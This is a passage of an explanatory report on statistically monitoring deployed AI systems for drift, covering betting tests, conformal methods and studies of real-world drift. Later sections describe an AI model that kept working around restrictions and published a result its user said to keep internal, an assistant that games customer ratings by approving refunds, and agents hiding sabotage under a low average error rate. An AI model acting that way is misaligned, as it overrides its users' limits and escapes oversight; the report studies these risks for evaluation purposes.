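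Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, divide the starting wealth among many bettors, one for each possible starting time. Each bettor keeps its share in cash until its turn comes, so a bettor that starts just after the change has lost nothing. Since the shares add up to 1, the proof of Ville's inequality still applies to the total. The bettor that starts at task s gets

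ln 2 × (1/ln(s + 1) − 1/ln(s + 2))

of the wealth, a share that shrinks slowly enough to leave something useful for late starters. Liu and colleagues also have each bettor spread its money over all possible bet sizes, which removes the need to choose λ.

In the retailer's case, a new bettor could start every week instead of at every task, so there would be fewer bettors and each would get a larger share. The share for week t could be 1/(t(t + 1)), the same series that divided the error allowance among the weekly bounds. The table shows about how many scored tasks it takes to raise an alarm after the failure rate jumps from 2% to 10%, assuming the bettors use the ideal λ and the change comes at the start of a week.

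| Test | Bad from the first task | Change after 400 tasks | Change after 4,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One constant bet | 145 | 900 | 7,700 |
| New bettor at every task | 190 | 630 | 770 |
| New bettor every week | 180 | 230 | 380 |
| One false alarm per 20,000 tasks allowed | 480 | 480 | 480 |

The last row uses a weaker guarantee. The operator gives every new bettor a full unit of wealth and sounds the alarm when any bettor's wealth reaches 20,000. A false alarm will eventually occur, but on average only after at least 20,000 scored tasks, which is 50 weeks for this retailer. In exchange, the delay in detecting a change does not depend on when the change comes.

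The stronger guarantee keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a fixed figure. Liu and colleagues prove that, under this guarantee, the worst delay grows at least logarithmically with the time before the change, even for a monitor that uses full knowledge of the distributions before and after. Their own method achieves this rate, whereas the delay of a constant bet grows in direct proportion to the time before the change.

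### Harmful and harmless changes

Many changes in the tasks do no harm. If a larger share of customers ask about orders, on which the assistant fails only 1% of the time, its overall failure rate goes down. A monitor that raises an alarm at every such change would make the operator withdraw an assistant that is doing better than before.

Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore test for a rise in the error rate itself. They compute an upper confidence bound on the error rate before release and compare it with a confidence sequence for the rate after release. A confidence sequence is a series of bounds, updated as data arrive, that all hold at once with a stated probability. The test raises an alarm when the lower bound on the new rate exceeds the upper bound on the old one by more than a tolerance the operator has chosen. Some of the tightest confidence sequences are built with betting methods but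 require the average to stay constant, so for drifting data Podkopaev and Ramdas use one that allows it to change.

They tested the method on images of handwritten digits distorted in several ways, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Shifting the digit to one side looks like the mildest distortion to a person, but it was the only one that consistently caused a harmful rise in the error rate. In a second experiment, they added three levels of artificial fog to photographs and monitored how often a set of candidate labels left out the correct one. Only the thickest fog consistently raised this miss rate by more than the tolerance of 5 points. How different the inputs look is therefore a poor guide to how much the errors will increase.

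When the data drift, the method tracks the average error rate since release, so a long good period can hide a recent bad one. If the retailer's assistant fails on 2% of tasks for 50 weeks and on 10% after that, the average passes 5% only after 30 weeks at the higher rate. The betting test of Timans and colleagues instead looks at the failure probability at each step. Its alarm is evidence that this probability exceeded the limit at some time, but not necessarily that it does now.

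Timans and colleagues compared the two quantities on a stream of photographs, gradually mixing in more pictures of house numbers that a detector was supposed to flag as foreign. They allowed an error rate of 10% and a 10% probability of false alarm. The plain average error rate, without a confidence margin, followed the true risk well but raised too many false alarms. The betting tests stayed within the false alarm limit but took longer to raise a true alarm. Of the methods with a guarantee, the multiplicative bet had the shortest delays.

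They found the same order on satellite images of land use, where a classifier trained on 11 years of images was tested on images from the next five. The miss rate fell slightly in the second year before rising steeply, so an operator who extrapolated from the early trend would have expected an improvement.

Timans and colleagues run a separate test for each possible setting of a decision threshold, and each test has its own guarantee over time. If an operator keeps switching to whichever setting still looks safe, these do not combine into one guarantee for all the settings used, unless the operator corrects for the number of tests.

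### Betting on ranks

A conformal test martingale uses bets to test for any change in a stream of scores. Each score might be the size of a prediction error or, if no right answers are available, the classifier's uncertainty about an input. The monitor ranks each new score among the earlier ones. If the data are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, so no betting strategy makes money on average. But if new scores keep landing near the top, bets on high ranks make money.

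The ranking gives weaker evidence of a change as new scores are added to the pool of earlier ones. Suppose there are 400 scores from before a change and all later scores are higher. At first, each new score ranks above the entire pool. After 400 new scores, the average new score ranks at about the 75th percentile, and after 3,600 at about the 55th, because more of the pool now comes from after the change.

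Liu and colleagues credit the remedy to earlier work in 2026 by Shaer and colleagues, who compare every new score with a fixed reference set. Because that set is a random sample, its errors would let a bettor make money even when nothing has changed. Shaer and colleagues therefore subtract an allowance from the return on each bet, in proportion to the possible error in the reference set. With 1,000 reference scores and 95% confidence, a simple version of this allowance means that betting makes money only if the average rank moves more than 4.3 percentage points from the middle. If the test level is also 5%, the probability of a false alarm is at most 9.75%, which includes the chance that the reference set's error exceeds the allowance.

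Liu and colleagues' method detects late changes faster than an earlier method. In one simulation, where the change raised the average score by one standard deviation, the earlier method took 24 observations to detect an immediate change but 216 to detect one that came after 4,000 normal observations. The new method detected 90% of these late changes within 72 observations, while the earlier one needed 245. When corrupted photographs followed 8,000 clean ones, the median delay was 51 for the new method and 245 for the earlier one. These tests can detect only changes that affect the chosen score, and Liu and colleagues leave the choice of score to future work.

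*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem that rank tests can raise alarms over harmless changes. Its example is a hospital system that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If more young adults arrive, whose risk is low and easy to predict, the system doesn't need retraining. WATCH runs a rank test on the inputs alone, and when this test finds a change, WATCH starts re-weighting the old data to match the new patients. A second test, which uses the right answers, raises an alarm only if the re-weighted data still fail to match.

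In data from a survey of medical spending, Prinster and colleagues created a shift that made the predictions slightly more reliable. The standard rank test raised an alarm anyway, but WATCH did not. When they changed the relation between inputs and answers, WATCH raised an alarm after 116 observations on average, while the sequential test of Podkopaev and Ramdas took 537. On two other datasets, WATCH took 190 and 173 observations, and the sequential test took about 600 and 800. The sequential test is slower partly because it requires evidence that the miss rate itself has risen, which takes extra data to bound the old rate. A rank test such as WATCH requires only evidence of a mismatch.

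Prinster and colleagues also use the two tests to diagnose the cause of a change. They attribute it to the inputs if both tests detect it, and to a change in what the right answers are if only the test that uses right answers does. The second diagnosis is weaker because the input test may have missed a small change. In the first four versions of their paper, they claimed that the weighted ranks were independent in general, but they later published a counterexample. The corrected theorem requires that, given the values of the earlier observations, each new observation does not depend on their order. The paper's experiments meet this condition, so its results still hold.

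### Models that learn from the errors they are monitored on

Some systems update themselves as right answers come in, and evaluators may monitor them with the same errors that drive the updates. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a rank test on these errors can lose its guarantee. The paper studied models that forecast 96 steps ahead and make a new forecast at every step. Two successive forecasts share 95 of their 96 right answers, so their errors are similar, and one bad stretch of data affects dozens of scores in a row. The scores are therefore not exchangeable, even if the data source has not changed.

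In a simulation without any real change, the test should have raised an alarm in at most about 3 of 60 runs. It raised one in 2 or 3 runs when each forecast was scored against new correct answers, and in 58 or 59 when forecasts shared some of those answers. This happened even with a model that did not learn. On five real data streams, the errors of unchanging models also triggered an alarm in all 45 runs. Scoring only every 96th forecast removes the overlap. This restores the guaranteed limit on false alarms in the simulation with a model that does not learn, but Han and colleagues have no such proof for a model that learns.

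Learning can cause false alarms in another way. In a second simulation, the model estimated the noise in the data as it went along. While the estimate was still settling, the scores rose steadily, and the monitor flagged the rise as drift in all 60 runs. When Han and colleagues fixed the noise estimate in advance, only 1 to 3 runs had alarms. A longer warm-up before monitoring also removed the false alarms. But fixing the estimate did not help on the real streams, so the unsettled estimate cannot explain the alarms there.

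Adaptation can also hide a real change. When Han and colleagues introduced a lasting shift, the adaptive model adjusted to it within one forecast horizon, and its errors looked normal again. Over the next 960 steps, a detector monitoring the unchanging model's errors raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs, while the same detector monitoring the adaptive model's errors never did. An operator may not mind the missing alarm if the adaptive model really has recovered, but would still want to know that the world has changed.

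The response to an alarm can also do damage. After one brief disturbance in a weather series, an automatic reset made the errors of two of the three models grow out of control. This evidence comes from only one adaptive model design, so it doesn't show how often self-monitoring fails elsewhere, but it is a reason to keep an unchanged copy of the system and score it on the same tasks.

### Monitoring without right answers

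The main objection to continued testing is that someone must establish the right answers. Scoring 400 conversations a week takes staff time, and some outcomes remain unknown for months. Many monitors therefore use only the system's inputs and outputs.

A monitor that sees only messages and replies cannot detect a change in the right answers alone. Suppose the retailer stops accepting returns, but customers write the same messages as before and the assistant still approves four in five refund requests, which make up 10% of its work. Its failure rate jumps from 2% to about 9%, but the monitor is exactly as likely to raise an alarm as it was under the old policy. If that probability was at most 5% before the change, it is still at most 5% afterward. In experiments by Prinster and colleagues, their input-only test likewise stayed low when only the relation between inputs and answers changed.

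One reply is to train an error predictor, a second model that estimates which answers are wrong. Amoukou and co-authors did this in 2024 to extend the approach of Podkopaev and Ramdas to data without labels. But the predictor may also become less reliable. Suppose it flags 60% of wrong answers and 2% of right ones. The operator can work out the failure rate from the share of flagged answers, as long as those two percentages stay the same. If the assistant begins to make unfamiliar mistakes, the failure rate may rise to 10% while the predictor flags only 20% of the wrong answers. The share of flagged answers is then 3.8%, and the operator, still using the old percentages, infers a failure rate of 3.1%.

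Even a small scoring error can ruin a long betting test. Suppose the retailer is testing a new version of the assistant and will release it once there is good evidence that it fails on less than 5% of tasks. The operator reverses the bet and multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ(0.05 − x). With λ = 0.63 and a true failure rate of 2%, the wealth reaches 20 after about 250 tasks. If the true rate is 5% or more and the scores are correct, the probability of a false release is at most 5%.

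Now let an automatic scorer drift out of calibration, so that it reports a failure rate up to ε too low. The expected value of each factor can then be as high as 1 + λε, and the same proof gives

P(false release within T tasks) ≤ 0.05(1 + λε)^T.

If ε is one percentage point, the bound is 24% after 250 tasks and reaches 100% after about 480.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine automatic scores with a few correct ones. Suppose an automatic judge scores 6,000 answers and fails 3% of them. Staff score another 400 answers and fail 4.5%, while the judge fails only 2.5% of the same 400. The judge seems to be too lenient by 2 points, so the corrected estimate is 5%. In general, the estimate is

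η × (judge's rate on the large sample) + (staff's rate on the small sample) − η × (judge's rate on the small sample).

The two terms with η cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. Zhang and colleagues use earlier data to choose η, the weight given to the judge. If the judge's scores barely correlate with the staff's, η falls towards zero and the estimate comes to depend only on the staff's scores.

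The method makes no assumption about the judge, but it needs correct scores for a random sample of current tasks at every step. At each step in the experiments, 1 example came with the right answer and 15 did not. Zhang and colleagues first gradually added more noise to photographs, so that the average error rate passed its limit at step 600. Their method raised an alarm at about step 760. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which used only the correct scores, raised one at about step 800. A method that used no correct scores raised no alarm before the experiment ended.

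They also monitored a small language model that answered exam questions, which became harder from step 200 on. Its average error rate passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500 and 530. The alarm came sooner with a better judge, at step 450 with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with a small language model.

The automatic scores thus shortened a delay of 200 or more steps by 30 to 40. The monitor allowed a 25% probability of false alarm by default. The scores help least with the change in the returns policy. A judge that still applies the old policy scores the 6,000 answers as before, so all the evidence of the change must come from the 400 that the staff have scored.

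If right answers arrive late, the operator can use an early sign of the outcome in the meantime. The retailer may learn only after 30 days whether a refund decision was correct, but it knows within a day whether the customer has written again. Suppose 60% of the conversations that customers reopened in the past were failures, compared with 1% of the others. The operator can then estimate this week's failure rate from the share of conversations reopened. This assumes that the two percentages have not changed since the last outcomes came in.

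The assumption fails if the retailer stops accepting returns. Customers whose refunds the assistant wrongly approves have no reason to complain, so the share of reopened conversations may even fall. The operator can check the two percentages when the outcomes arrive, but only for decisions made 30 days earlier. For decisions since then, the operator still relies on an assumption about how the distribution changes. To avoid that assumption, someone has to establish the right answers early for a random sample of recent decisions, for instance by having staff check those decisions against the current policy.

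## How fast and how smoothly real deployments drift

The retailer's evaluation covers seven weeks if the failure rate rises by no more than 0.2 percentage points a week. To justify such a limit, the operator needs evidence that tasks like the retailer's change slowly, and that the pace of change in one period helps predict the pace in the next. Researchers have measured drift in lending, medicine, underground navigation and the use of language models. They seldom report a failure rate on a random sample of current work, so their results rarely give a value for the drift limit Δ, but they give some idea of what drift looks like outside simulations.

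### Random and chronological tests

Before release, developers often test a model on a random split. They shuffle their records, train the model on most of them and test it on the rest. Both parts then contain the same mixture of dates, people and devices, so the test cannot reveal drift. In a chronological split, they train the model on earlier records and test it on later ones.

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) describes an early example of the difference. In a handwriting-recognition competition run by the US standards agency NIST, Census workers wrote the training samples and high-school students wrote the test samples. Systems with less than 1% error on other samples from the Census workers did much worse on the students' handwriting. When Yann LeCun later built the MNIST benchmark, he put samples from both groups into both the training and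 test sets. This made the two sets alike, but a score on MNIST no longer showed how well a system would read handwriting from a new kind of writer.

Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, measured how much a random split can overstate performance. They trained models to locate a person in a mine using a smartphone's magnetic sensor, since the rock distorts the earth's magnetic field differently from place to place. In a former silver mine, the models had to distinguish 95 locations, most of them counted once for each walking direction. The score was macro-averaged precision, which is the share of the model's predictions of each location that are correct, averaged across locations with equal weight.

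Across 112 model settings, the median score was 0.992 on a random split, 0.797 on a phone that had supplied no training data, and 0.532 when the person carrying the phone was new as well. Compared setting by setting, the random split overstated the score by a median of 0.14 with a new phone and 0.41 with a new person. The passage of time did not cause these gaps, because all the recordings came from one campaign. The models classified overlapping stretches of each recording, and neighbouring stretches could share up to 99.86% of their data, so the random split put near-copies of many test cases into the training set.

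The random split was also a poor way to choose a model. Among the 96 settings that used more than the field's overall strength, the ranking on the random split had almost no correlation with the ranking for a new phone or a new person. In a second mine, the best score was again highest on the random split (0.999), lower with a new phone (0.826) and lowest with a new person (0.611).

Platte and colleagues returned to the silver mine 34 months after the first recordings and tested the unchanged models at the 42 of 95 locations that were still accessible. With the inputs that worked best, the median score was 0.422. It had been 0.656 over all 95 locations in the original test with the same person, whose recordings had not been used for training.

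A fall of 23 points spread evenly over 34 months would be 0.16 points a week, within a drift limit of 0.2. But measurements from two dates cannot show whether the fall was gradual, and changes in the mine may not have caused it. The phone was a new model, and the noise in phone sensors is about as large as the magnetic differences between locations. The researchers also had to reconstruct the positions of markers that were no longer there. If predictions of a neighbouring location count as correct, the score rises to 0.636, although this rule also helps guesses. Platte and colleagues therefore treat the 23 points as an upper limit on the effect of changes in the magnetic field. Switching to a new phone is a sudden change, but an operator can anticipate it.

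### Lending and medicine

In *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, Rahman and Tabassum (2026) trained a credit-scoring model on loans issued before 2010 and tested it, unchanged, on the loans issued in each year from 2010 to 2018. Their data contain 1.35 million loans, about a fifth of which ended in default. Their main measure was AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted than to a randomly chosen one who repaid. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

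The unchanged model had an average AUC of 0.608, compared with 0.661 for a model retrained every year on the previous three years of loans. The difference of 0.053 measures the benefit of retraining, not how much the old model's performance declined after release. The old model was trained only on loans issued between mid-2007 and the end of 2009, during the financial crisis, and may have been poorly suited to later borrowers from the start.

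A third policy supports this reading. It retrained the model only once in nine years and adjusted its predicted probabilities twice, yet its average AUC was 0.641, which closed about 60% of the gap between the unchanged model and yearly retraining. If steady ageing had caused most of that gap, a single retraining should have helped less. However, Rahman and Tabassum used the same nine years to tune the rule for when to retrain, so the policy had the benefit of hindsight.

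They describe the unchanged model's decline after 2012 as gradual, and one of their calculations gives this some support. For each pair of successive years, they added the change in AUC to the change in calibration error, which is the typical gap between predicted and actual default rates. The average for the unchanged model was 0.032. When they drew years at random, 95% of the averages were between 0.033 and 0.078. They meant this range as a margin of error, but 0.032 falls just below it, which shows that neighbouring years were more alike than years picked at random. A single large step between two stable levels would produce the same pattern, and nine yearly results are too few to distinguish such a step from a gradual decline.

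The study has other weaknesses. It treats each year's defaults as known by the end of the year, though many borrowers default later. It has no random-split baseline, so it cannot show how much a random split would have overstated later performance. The preprint still contains unfilled citation placeholders, which suggests nobody checked it closely before posting.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) reviews several long-term studies of medical models. One used 1.83 million Maryland hospital records from 2016–2018 to test four models that predict at emergency admission whether a patient will die in hospital. The models remained useful for more than a year after training, then declined gradually. Cross-validation on held-back data poorly predicted how long they would remain useful. Another study tested five models of heart surgery risk on British data from 2012–2019. Their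 performance also declined, which the researchers attributed to changes in the data and in which variables mattered most.

Over nine years, seven models that predict acute kidney injury remained as good at ranking patients by risk, but their calibration worsened. Guan and colleagues attribute this to changes in how common the injury was and in how it related to the predictors.

Whether such a model has held up depends on how a hospital uses it. If doctors give extra monitoring to the 100 patients with the highest predicted risk, only the ranking matters. If they treat everyone with a predicted risk above 20%, and the predictions drift to twice the true risk, they will start treating patients whose true risk is just over 10%. The same model's failure rate on the same patients can therefore rise under one scoring rule and stay level under another.

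### Language models on newer tasks

Thomas and colleagues kept the models fixed and varied the date of the tasks. They tested 19 versions of open-source models on 12 sets of dated tasks, including patents, court cases, news and software vulnerabilities. They also tested two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on two of the sets, and those results show that drift can raise a score as well as lower it. Both versions answered questions about later news better than those about earlier news, but they were worse at matching citations in later scientific papers.

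To find out how quickly an evaluation becomes outdated, Thomas and colleagues used the score from one period to predict the score in a later one. In the yearly data, the errors grew steadily as the gap widened from one year to eight. In the monthly data, they grew smoothly as the gap widened from one month to 48, and the largest errors grew most. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, the error in predicting the next month's score was more than twice as large with a 12-month-old evaluation as with a one-month-old one.

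But the average over many tasks can drift smoothly even when individual tasks change suddenly. Suppose each task's score is constant except for one sudden jump, which is equally likely in any of ten years. A one-year-old evaluation misses the jump 10% of the time, and a four-year-old one misses it 40% of the time. The average error therefore grows steadily with the evaluation's age, although no score drifts gradually. Such jumps could also explain why the largest errors grew most. An operator with a single deployment would see a sudden jump rather than the smooth average.

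The study also differs from a real deployment. Much of the test material is older than the models, so they may have seen some of it in training. Some of the test sets don't account for changes in the right answers. For example, Thomas and colleagues scored answers against the current patent classification, even for patents granted in 2006.

They also found a sudden change in the web text that developers use to train language models. Between 2013 and 2025, this text became steadily less like the text from 2013, but its topics shifted most sharply in 2017. That year, the number of different websites doubled in one collection and tripled in two others. Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three, had just widened its coverage, so the web itself may not have changed much. Similarly, if the retailer adds its assistant to a phone app, the mix of messages may change overnight even though existing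 customers behave as before.

After release, users also ask about events more recent than the model's training data. *TiEBe* (2025), a test of how well models recall notable world events, reports that accuracy was roughly stable for events from 2015 to 2022 and dropped markedly for those from 2023 to 2025, in line with the models' training cutoffs. Most models also refused to answer more often.

A step like this can still make the failure rate rise gradually. Suppose a model fails on 2% of questions about events before its cutoff and on 60% of questions about later ones. If the share of questions about later events grows by one percentage point a month, the failure rate rises by 0.58 points a month. The failure set stays the same, and the operator can see the cause in the dates of the events that users ask about.

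Performance does not always fall after the cutoff. *FOReCAst* (2025) tested models on predictions of future events and found no systematic decline as the events moved further past the cutoff. Its explanation is that forecasting depends less on stored facts than on reasoning under uncertainty.

How an evaluator writes the questions can also determine whether a decline appears. *Test of Time* (2025) tested eight leading models on questions about scientific papers from a 26-month period. Performance fell after the cutoff when the researchers turned the papers into fill-in-the-blank questions, but not when a language model wrote questions about the same papers. Rephrasing older test questions with a language model could also remove a decline that others had reported. To measure drift, an operator therefore needs tasks in the form users send them.

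Models are particularly likely to fail when the right answer has changed. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), which is mainly about questions on statutes, describes an earlier test of eight language models on medical questions. The models did much worse on questions that required an up-to-date verdict, and they often gave the outdated one. The retailer's assistant makes the same mistake when it applies the old return period.

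### New users and new model versions

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, studied changes in what users ask, using WildChat, a collection of conversations with OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. They fine-tuned pairs of smaller language models on users' prompts and the answers to them. In each pair, one model was trained on prompts of the same kind as the test prompts, and the other on prompts from an earlier period, a different group of users or a different region. GPT-4o then judged which of the two answered each test prompt better.

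Seegmiller and Preum report a "73% average loss" in performance. This is the share of comparisons that the mismatched model lost, averaged over all settings, not a fall in accuracy. The average also combines results for time mismatch with very different results for the other two kinds of mismatch.

| Source of the mismatched model's training prompts | Lost | Won | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier period | 44% | 37% | 16% |
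| Different user group | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Different region | 88% | 1% | 9% |

Excluding ties, the models trained on earlier prompts lost about 54% of the comparisons, versus the 50% expected if both models were equally good. The effect of time was small within this one-year period, though it tended to grow as the gap lengthened.

It is less clear why the other two results are so extreme. Seegmiller and Preum scored the similarity between sets of prompts from 0 to 1. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96, while prompts from different periods averaged 0.54 and those from different user groups averaged 0.61. The loss rate was twice as high for user groups as for periods, even though the user groups' prompts were slightly more alike. Differences in the answers may have contributed. WildChat's answers came from several OpenAI models, and if user groups had used different ones,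 the paired models learned from different answers as well as different prompts.

Seegmiller and Preum also read 30 pairs of earlier and later prompts, which they had selected to bring out the contrast. The later prompts tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions, but pairs selected this way do not show how common the change was.

The experiment suggests that new groups of users may matter more than a year of ordinary change. Such a group can arrive in a single week when a company opens in another country. The experiment gives no value for Δ because it does not follow one system's failure rate over time.

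A commercial language model can also change while the tasks stay the same. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs.

The best-known study of this kind is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) by Chen, Zaharia and Zou. They gave the same tasks to the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes, including that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. Because the tasks were the same, they measured a change in the system, not drift in the tasks. Critics also disputed the scoring. One test counted even a correct program as a failure if the model had put formatting marks around it.

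### Whether past drift predicts later drift

Thomas and colleagues come closest to testing whether past drift predicts later drift. For yearly scores, predicting that the next score would equal the latest one gave about a third less error than using the average of all earlier scores. The reduction was about a fifth for monthly scores and 45% on LiveCodeBench. But the latest score can be a good predictor of the next one even when the pace of change is unpredictable, so these results don't show that past drift predicts later drift.

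Forecasting methods that use the whole series of monthly scores did better still. At least part of the improvement must come from averaging out noise, because exponential smoothing, which only averages past scores with more weight on recent ones, also did better than the latest score alone. Some of the other methods extend past trends, but their success doesn't by itself show that drift continues at a steady pace. Extending a trend can also mislead, as it would have with the satellite images of Timans and colleagues.

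None of these studies shows whether drift is seasonal. Yearly results would average out a January rush of refund requests, and the WildChat data cover little more than one year, so almost no month appears twice. To find seasonal patterns, the retailer would have to look at several years of its own records.

Published studies probably make decline look more common than it is. Researchers who propose a monitor or a retraining schedule need data on which an unchanged model gets worse. Gibbs and Candès, for example, tested 12 stocks but showed results for four on which the fixed method had clearly failed. A hospital that checks its model after two years and finds no change has less to publish. The size of this bias is unknown. It should be smaller in the work of Thomas and colleagues, who needed dated task sets, not ones with a known decline, and who report both rising and falling scores. The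 retailer's weekly scores do not have this bias, but 400 a week are too few to reveal a drift of 0.2 points from one week to the next.

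## When a good average is not enough

So far the retailer's operator has mostly counted wrong answers without considering how much harm each one does. If the assistant wrongly approves a £30 refund, the retailer loses £30 and can correct the mistake before next week. If it gives a customer's address to a violent former partner, no correction can undo the harm. An average failure rate may be all the retailer needs to know about refunds, but it is little help in predicting whether a disaster will happen.

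### Low stakes

Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), made this distinction precise in 2021. His post *Low stakes alignment* defines a situation as low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and only the average matters over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

His formal version uses two quantities. The first, ρ, is the largest loss a single decision can cause, including through its later consequences. The second, k, is the number of decisions the system makes before training can take account of an earlier one (the latency). Their product, ρk, is the most damage the system can do before retraining takes effect. The goal is to lose at most on the order of ρk√T over T decisions compared with an aligned system, so that the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero as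 T grows.

Suppose the assistant handles 2,000 refund requests a week. A wrong refund decision costs at most £30, and the retailer retrains the assistant every week, so ρk is £60,000. Over 100 weeks, the bound ρk√T is about £27 million, which is more than the £6 million the retailer would lose if every refund decision were wrong. Christiano's argument covers only k = 1 in detail, and the retailer can reduce its problem to that case by treating each week's refunds as one large decision. The bound is then £60,000 × √100, or £600,000, which equals the loss from ten weeks of entirely wrong decisions. Both figures assume that the unstated constant in the bound is 1. If the retailer can afford to lose £600,000, its refunds are low-stakes.

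Christiano argues that drift needs no separate solution in such a setting. After a change, the system may do badly for a while, but it learns from the new tasks, and the harm in the meantime is small by assumption. The remaining problem is to find a good training objective, a score that rewards what people want. The argument resembles the regret bounds for gradient descent. Those bounds require convex losses, which neural networks do not have, so Christiano offers only a heuristic argument that similar bounds should hold for them, and says he would change his mind if experiments showed otherwise.

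Small losses can still add up to a disaster. Christiano describes a world in which every large change takes thousands of small steps, and things go badly wrong because people do not understand the steps. Suppose the retailer's assistant is trained to maximize customer ratings. Customers give higher ratings when it approves refunds, so it approves a few more each week. Retraining makes this worse because refunds approved by mistake also raise the ratings.

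One reader replied that although the system may no longer have to generalise to unfamiliar tasks, the training signal still does. When the returns policy changes, whoever scores the answers must already know the new rule. Another reader suggested comparing the system with the staff or software people would otherwise use, instead of with the best model training could find. A later commenter on *Low stakes alignment* was more optimistic, saying that existing techniques were good enough to call the low-stakes problem solved. The commenter offered no experiment and expected nothing close to a formal proof.

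### A low error rate can hide a coordinated failure

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) applies Christiano's idea to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In this one, the agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. After about 12 hours it sends back a research paper, and the company resets the data centre. During training, two AI systems debate whether an answer is right, and the outcome determines the reward. The same training continues during deployment to keep the share of errors below a limit ε.

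Nobody can predict the remaining errors, so Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, in which each one is a deliberate step towards sabotage. Under this assumption, the agent is safe only if sabotage takes more bad actions than the agent can commit in one run.

A limit on the average error rate does not establish that sabotage is unlikely. Suppose each run has 1,000 actions, the limit ε is 1%, and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. If errors were independent and occurred at that rate, about one run in five million would contain 30 or more. But an agent could also average 1% by making 30 errors in a random third of its runs and none in the rest. The safety case therefore needs a limit on the errors in each run.

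Two parts of the argument fail when stakes are high, because a few errors may be enough to cause a catastrophe and retraining afterwards comes too late. Buhl and colleagues suggest applying similar training to candidate actions before the agent carries them out. They do not think current techniques support a strong version of the argument, even when stakes are low.

### How many tests a rare failure needs

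When a single failure is unacceptable, an evaluator hopes to find none. A system with failure rate p passes n independent tasks with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the upper bound on p after a perfect test:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

At 20,000 tasks a week, the retailer's assistant handles about a million a year, so a failure rate of one in a million means roughly one revealed address a year. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the operator needs about three million tasks without a failure. Scoring that many would take 144 years at 400 tasks a week, or 150 weeks if staff scored every answer. One failure in the sample would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million tasks.

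By the end of those 150 weeks, the oldest tasks are almost three years old. If the failure rate has changed over that period, the bound still holds for its average, but not for the latest week. An average of one in a million could mean 149 weeks without a failure, followed by one in which the assistant reveals three addresses. Forecasting the failure rate for the following week also requires a very tight limit on drift.

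The operator could add a filter that blocks messages containing someone else's address. If the assistant completes 30,000 test tasks without a leak, its leak rate is below one in 10,000. If the filter also catches all 300 test leaks, it misses fewer than one in 100. Each bound has its own 5% chance of error. Multiplying the two bounds gives a leak rate below one in a million from about 30,300 tests, but only if the filter catches the assistant's real leaks at least as reliably as the test leaks. If it misses the unusual address formats that the assistant tends to leak, it may prevent nothing. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), which concerns systems built from several stages, rejects a multiplicative bound of this kind as unsafe.

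### Tests that never reach the failure

The 3/n rule assumes that the test tasks have the same distribution as the real ones. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers systems that behave differently under a hidden condition that is rare in testing but common in deployment. If each test has probability ε of including the condition, the probability that m tests all miss it is about e^(−mε). Suppose the assistant reveals addresses only to people who claim to be police officers, and one test task in 1,000 includes such a claim. A sample of 400 test tasks will miss the problem 67% of the time.

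Liu makes a more general argument in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions* (ICML 2026). An evaluator's tests reach only some of the situations that can arise in deployment. An unsafe system may behave like a safe one in every situation the tests reach and fail in others, so the tests produce the same evidence for both. This is the two-futures argument with two systems instead of two futures. If each test has only a probability ε of reaching a failure, detecting one takes at least on the order of 1/ε tests.

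Liu concludes that behavioural tests can certify a deployment only with a "bridge assumption" that links test conditions to deployment conditions. This could be a limit on how the system can behave, or trusted evidence from something other than its behaviour. Without one, tests can still find faults and estimate risk on the tested distribution. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* defines a certificate as applying only to the task mix and model version tested.

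OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which longer tasks exposed failures that earlier tests had missed. The model, which was in limited internal use, was designed to work on its own for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way around it. Some of its steps seemed acceptable individually but together led to a result that nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, added monitoring of whole sessions and then restored limited access.

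In one incident, the model published a result that its user had told it to share only internally. OpenAI withdrew the result quickly, but other people had already used it in their own work. No serious harm followed, but withdrawal could also come too late for a leaked address. The case does not isolate the effect of longer tasks, because the model was also new. The evidence is the developer's own account, which does not include how often the failures occurred.

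### Retraining on recent tasks

Frequent retraining on recent tasks is an attractive safeguard when stakes are low, because it requires no forecast and a new kind of task can do damage only until the system has learned from it. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues built a model for which this safeguard does not work (*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, 2026).

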